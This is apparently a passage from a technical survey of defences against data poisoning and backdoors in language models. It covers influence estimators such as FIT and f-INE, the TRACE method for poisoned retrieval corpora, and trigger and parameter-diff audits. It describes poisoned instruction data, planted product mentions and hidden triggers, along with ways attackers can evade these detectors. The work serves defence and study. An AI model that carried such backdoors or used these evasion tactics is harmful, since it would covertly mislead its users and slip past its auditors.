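This procedure misses a target that falls outside the top tenth in the first phase, because the defender never computes its full tail score, which might have been the highest in the set. Screening can tolerate some error, since the target only has to be among the top 12 or so. Hammoudeh and Lowd used this procedure for their text results and saw no meaningful loss, with FIT finding the targets almost perfectly.

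Screening with only the last checkpoint may work less well against other attacks, since that checkpoint was the worst choice for finding image poison. Its results also varied for text. For one review, the AUPRC for finding the poison had a standard deviation of 0.213 over ten trials. This method may also miss poison that looks harmless by the end of training. Screening with three checkpoints spread over the training run would raise the total to about 110 hours.

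### What changes when the model writes text

The text model in these experiments, RoBERTa, only chooses between "positive" and "negative". A generative language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The prediction to explain is then the whole answer, and its log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens:

log p(answer | prompt) = sum, over the tokens j, of log p(token j | prompt and earlier tokens)

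The defender can take the gradient of this sum and compute GAS as before, but most tokens may have nothing to do with the attack. Suppose a poisoned assistant writes 200 words of sound advice on home insurance and adds one sentence recommending a particular insurer. The gradient for the answer mostly reflects the sound advice, so the poisoned training examples behind the recommendation may not stand out. Scoring each sentence separately would help, but the defender would have many more predictions to check.

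Ordinary words in the training data cause a similar problem. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to find the web text that makes language models write toxic answers. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens, deleted the documents with the most influence on a set of toxic answers, and retrained. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

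Many high-ranking documents were full of common tokens, such as punctuation and "the", so Coalson and colleagues subtracted each document's influence on harmless answers and scored its tokens individually. Penalising the model during training for predicting the selected tokens reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten. Their method finds harmful training text but not an attack's target, because it starts from examples of toxic answers. The toxic text came from ordinary web pages, so the experiment did not test a deliberate attack.

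A second obstacle is that generated text has no classes. FIT works better when the defender compares predictions within a class, but two generated answers rarely match. The defender could compare answers within a task, such as summaries with other summaries, but influence may still vary widely. An answer about an obscure village may depend on three copies of one web page, while an answer about Paris draws on thousands of pages, so the answer about the village would look more like a target.

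The removal loop also needs a new stopping rule. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so a change in wording does not show that the attack has failed. The defender would have to sample many answers and count how often the insurer still appears.

Finally, the training set may be too large to check. Coalson and colleagues estimate that scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on an Nvidia H100, a much faster card than the K80. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 145,000 hours. They cut the time for a billion tokens to 7.5 hours by using faster arithmetic and a 160-million-parameter model. The smaller model worked for toxicity, but a small model may respond to poison differently from the large model an attacker has targeted.

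Many organisations download a model that someone else trained, without its training data, and fine-tune it on a few thousand examples of their own. They can use influence estimates to trace poison in the fine-tuning data, which is small enough to check, but not in the original training data.

### Finding poisoned instructions with f-INE

In instruction tuning, a developer fine-tunes a language model on example instructions and suitable responses. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Panda and colleagues tested their influence estimator, f-INE, on poisoned instruction-tuning data. They took LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples, and added 50 examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion whose responses answer the instruction normally but include a negative remark. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on the combined set. On two-choice test questions, it chose the negative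 answer 40% more often for Biden and 60% more often for abortion than a model tuned on clean data.

To score a training example, f-INE compares batches that contain it with batches that don't. At each of 100 checkpoints, it measures how closely the gradients of both kinds of batch match the gradient of the test question. It subtracts the similarity measured on a second model, trained alongside the first, to make the values from successive checkpoints less dependent on one another. The result is 100 values with the example and 100 without. If a threshold separates the two sets with error rates α and β, the influence is:

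μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the two sets look the same, μ is 0. If the best threshold is wrong 10% of the time for each set, μ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56.

Panda and colleagues describe this as estimating influence in a single training run, although the second model roughly doubles the work. The main benefit is that the results are more stable between training runs. In their test on handwritten digits, f-INE had an agreement score of 0.94 between runs, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.56 to 0.74 for influence functions, TracIn and TRAK, according to the conference poster.

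On Llama, f-INE placed more than 60% of the Biden poison in the top fifth of its ranking. LESS, an existing method, placed 44% there, and a random ranking would place 20%. LESS averages cosine similarities over checkpoints, much as GAS does. GAS ranked nearly all the poisoned film reviews above the clean ones, so 44% is a large drop. One possible reason is that the Biden instructions vary widely in topic and wording, and the test questions have a different format from the training examples.

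In one poisoned example, the prompt is a request for a story in which Biden remembers his childhood, and the response is only slightly negative. The example's gradient closely matched the test question's at a few checkpoints and hardly at all at the others. LESS missed it because the average similarity was low, while f-INE ranked it in the top 10%. GAS also adds up similarities over all checkpoints, so it could miss poisoned examples whose gradients match the target's at only a few of them.

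Even f-INE's ranking is too imprecise for automatic removal. The top fifth contains more than 200 examples, of which only about 30 are Biden poison. Deleting the whole fifth would remove far more clean data than poison and still miss up to 20 biased instructions about Biden. f-INE also finds only the poison, not the attack's target, since the researchers supplied the ten test questions for each subject. A defender could use f-INE within FIT in place of GAS, but Panda and colleagues did not test whether it could pick out questions about Biden from a list of ordinary questions.

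### Tracing answers in poisoned documents

Many language models use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question and gives it to the model. An attacker can plant false documents in that collection without changing the training data.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present a method called TRACE for detecting this attack. It measures the influence of tokens in the retrieved documents, so its gradients are with respect to the model's input and not its parameters:

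1. For each retrieved document, find the tokens that most affect the probability that the model begins with "Yes, the answer is:". Ignore punctuation, very common words and words from the question.
2. Keep the words and phrases that are influential in several documents.
3. For each of these, find the tokens that most affect the probability of the phrase itself.
4. Raise an alert if the same influential tokens again recur across several documents.

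TRACE looks for a group of sources that push the model towards the same answer, much as FIT looks for a group of training examples. It flags the questions under attack, which are the targets, and often identifies the false answer too. Chen and colleagues tested it on six models, most of them with between four and eight billion parameters. The attacker planted five false documents for each question, and the system retrieved five documents. With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions, averaged over three of the models. With more sensitive settings, its alerts included part of the planted answer about 90% of the time on two of the three question sets and more than 70% on the third.

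Checking a question took between one and nine seconds, depending on the model. The check is fast because it compares only five documents, whereas FIT has to compare a whole training set.

TRACE's false alarm rate is too high for it to block answers by itself. If ten of 1,000 questions are under attack, it would flag about nine of them and 130 ordinary ones. It also can't distinguish false agreement among documents from true agreement. On 17 questions where at least three genuine documents supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. TRACE doesn't cover attacks that use a single planted document, since nothing would recur.

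### Defenders without the training data

A defender who has only the model can't compute an influence profile. They can still look for signs of an attack in the model's behaviour or parameters, especially if they also have the base model (the version before fine-tuning).

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, consider attacks that affect a whole task. For example, a poisoned writing assistant might mention one airline in every short dialogue it writes. There is no trigger phrase, and the auditor knows neither the task nor the planted content. Their method needs only the outputs of the two models:

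1. Give both models prompts from 141 candidate tasks and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token.
2. Select the three tasks on which the models differ most.
3. Sample responses to those tasks from both models.
4. Report an attack if at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses contain the same new phrase, one that never appears in the base model's responses.

The second half of the method is necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions. Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report that it can locate the target task and the planted content in a range of settings, with few false positives on clean models. The method was more likely to detect attacks that worked more often.

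The method can't find a target task that is missing from the auditor's list. An attacker could also stay below the 60% threshold by making the planted phrase appear in only half of the responses, or by varying it. A harmless phrase can reach the threshold too, such as a slogan that a company has trained its assistant to put at the end of every message. Since the auditor never sees the training data, a positive result doesn't show which examples to delete.

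*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who has the model's parameters and knows what behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model for comparison. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion parameters, then tested four ways of finding the triggers. Recovering a trigger also identifies the targets, because any suitable input that contains the trigger is a target.

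The simplest approach worked best. It added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found it, but they did find other strings that made the models misbehave, so a defender could mistake an ordinary weakness for a backdoor.

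In the successful search, Hughes and colleagues added the true trigger to the list of candidates, an advantage a real defender would lack. A defender could test every token in a model's vocabulary, but testing longer triggers quickly becomes impractical, since there are 576 million ordered pairs of 24,000 tokens. Some backdoors in the collection also respond to a whole phrase, a style of writing or the subject of the prompt. The researchers conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor. They suggest treating a model that is unusually easy to manipulate as suspicious even if nobody can find the trigger.

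A defender with both models can also compare their parameters. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the differences into ranked lists of words. On backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, their best method ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This test can compare methods but cannot serve as a detector, because a real auditor would not know which word to look for. Attackers can also hide the change. Training the backdoored model to match the base model on ordinary prompts defeated comparisons of outputs and internal activity, and rearranging the model's internal units defeated comparisons of parameters. No tested method withstood both.

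### Target identification on generative models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have shown that influence estimates can identify the targets of a training-set attack on a large generative model. The closest methods each do only part of this. f-INE traces poisoned training examples in an eight-billion-parameter model, but only from questions the researchers supplied. TRACE finds attacked questions, but the poison is in retrieved documents rather than training data. Localize-and-Detect finds the target of a training-set attack without influence estimates, but it identifies only the broad task attacked and can't trace the examples responsible.

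A first test could extend the LIMA experiment by mixing a few questions about Biden with 200 ordinary ones, computing an influence profile for each, and measuring how highly the tail score ranks the Biden questions. With only about 1,100 training examples, the computation would be manageable. It is less clear whether the poison would form a visible group in those profiles, since even a method that was given the questions ranked many of the biased instructions below clean ones.
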